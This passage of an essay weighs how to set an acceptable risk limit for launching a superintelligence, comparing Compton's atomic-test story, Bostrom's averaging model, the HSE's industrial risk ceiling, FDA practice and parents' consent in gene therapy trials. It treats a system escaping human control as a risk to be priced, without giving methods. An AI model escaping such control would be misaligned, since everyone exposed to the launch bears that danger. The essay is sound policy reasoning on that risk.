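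The Compton story also mixes up an estimate of danger with a limit on it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* calls the story apocryphal and gives the estimate as less than 3 in 100,000. In the version that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, after interviewing Compton, three in a million is the highest risk at which he would have gone ahead. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, that limit allowed for some 7,000 expected deaths. If the story is true, a few scientists chose the limit without asking the other people it put at risk.

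Tegmark's proposal would not settle who chooses the limit, but the better estimate of the danger it provides would still be useful. If a company announced that its next system had a 5 percent chance of escaping control, the student, the dying man and their governments could each compare that number with the risk they would accept. At present, they have to guess how dangerous the company thinks its system is and how much danger the company considers acceptable.

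### Why one limit may still be the right rule

A common limit may still be justified even though individuals disagree strongly about acceptable risk. Two patients with different limits can take different drugs, but launching a superintelligence would expose the student and the dying man to the same danger, whatever each prefers. Somebody has to choose a single launch date, and a public limit at least makes that choice visible.

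A ceiling on risk can also protect people whose interests are outweighed when everyone's are added together. Bostrom's averaging method supported a launch at risks of up to 77 percent even if only a tenth of humanity got the long lives. A regulator who followed HSE's method would imagine someone outside that tenth and ask whether the risk to her was tolerable. Everybody faces the same probability of dying in a failed launch, so the most important hypothetical person to consider is the one with the most to lose and the least to gain.

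Such a ceiling would also be harder to argue away. The limits from Bostrom's and Jones's models rise with the promised benefit, and nobody can yet check whether a launch would bring 1,400 years of life or 20. A company could therefore defend almost any danger by promising a larger benefit. If lawmakers fixed the limit in advance, the company would have to meet it by making its system safer.

Outsiders can check a public number, but less easily for a superintelligence than for a factory, because HSE can count accidents at similar plants and nobody has launched a superintelligence before. Even for ordinary industry, HSE warns against relying on numerical risk estimates alone. When the likelihood of a disaster is highly uncertain, it assumes that the disaster will happen and concentrates on the consequences. Applying this approach to a launch that might kill everyone would come close to banning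 it. A more lenient government could publish a limit and have independent experts examine the company's estimate, including the tests and assumptions behind it. The experts might still get the probability wrong, but the company could no longer call a risk "acceptable" without showing how large it thought the risk was.

A strict ceiling harms people who can't wait, such as the man with a year to live. Under a limit that covers only dangers from AI, his death does not count as a harm. HSE's method is less one-sided than its ceiling suggests, because HSE also examines whether reducing one danger would increase another. It also tolerates normally unacceptable risks for a short time when emergency services are saving lives. The dying man could argue that a launch is a rescue too, but it would endanger everyone else, while a fire crew risks mainly its own members, who signed up for the job.

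None of this determines how high the limit should be. HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 reflects what Britain tolerates from industry, and a society that expected much more from superintelligence could reasonably choose a higher one. The case for a common limit is strongest when the people who choose it don't profit from the launch and separately consider the young, the dying and those who would gain nothing before setting it.

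### More than one patient on the table

Bostrom's heart patient decides about her own operation. If she accepts a 10 percent risk of death and dies, no other patient is harmed. An AI launch exposes everyone to the same risk, so one person's consent also puts everyone else in danger.

The FDA respects disagreement about risk by letting some patients use a device and others avoid it. This approach doesn't work for catastrophic AI risk, because a government can't give each person a different probability of catastrophe, even if everyone explained their limits in detail. It would have to overrule either the people who want to wait or those who want to go ahead, and neither group could opt out.

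The closest medical parallel is a parent deciding for a child. *Gene therapy as a potential therapeutic option for Duchenne muscular dystrophy* reports on interviews with parents of boys who have this fatal muscle-wasting disease, including their views on a gene therapy with a 1 percent risk of death. Seven of the 17 parents found that risk highly worrying or unacceptable, and they tended to have younger children. Several parents wanted to wait until their child was mature enough to take part in the decision. The disease made most parents more willing to take risks, but several became more cautious.

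Parents may accept a different level of risk for a child than patients would choose for themselves. *Patients', Parents', and Physicians' Risk-Benefit Trade-Off Preferences for Crohn's Disease Treatments* (2007) found that parents of children with Crohn's accepted more risk than adult patients did to relieve severe symptoms, and less to relieve moderate ones. Parents at least know the child and will live with the result, whereas the head of an AI company knows almost none of the people affected by a launch and may become very rich if it succeeds.

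A surgeon normally doesn't risk dying in the operation, but the head of an AI company would face the same danger as everyone else, which gives him a reason to be careful. Sharing the danger doesn't make him a fair representative, though, and his willingness to take the risk is only one person's consent, like the heart patient's. He may be 75, love gambling, or value the chance of becoming immortal far more than the people around him do.

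Before a new operation becomes routine, surgeons also try it on a small number of volunteers, and they can stop if too many die. Companies can test an AI system in many ways before launch, but the first full trial of a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk of death, not just volunteers.

The dying man could still take some of these gambles without putting the student at risk. If an AI system short of superintelligence designs a drug for his disease, his doctors could offer him a place in an early trial, even if most healthy people would refuse the risk. He might accept a 50 percent chance that the drug kills him next week.
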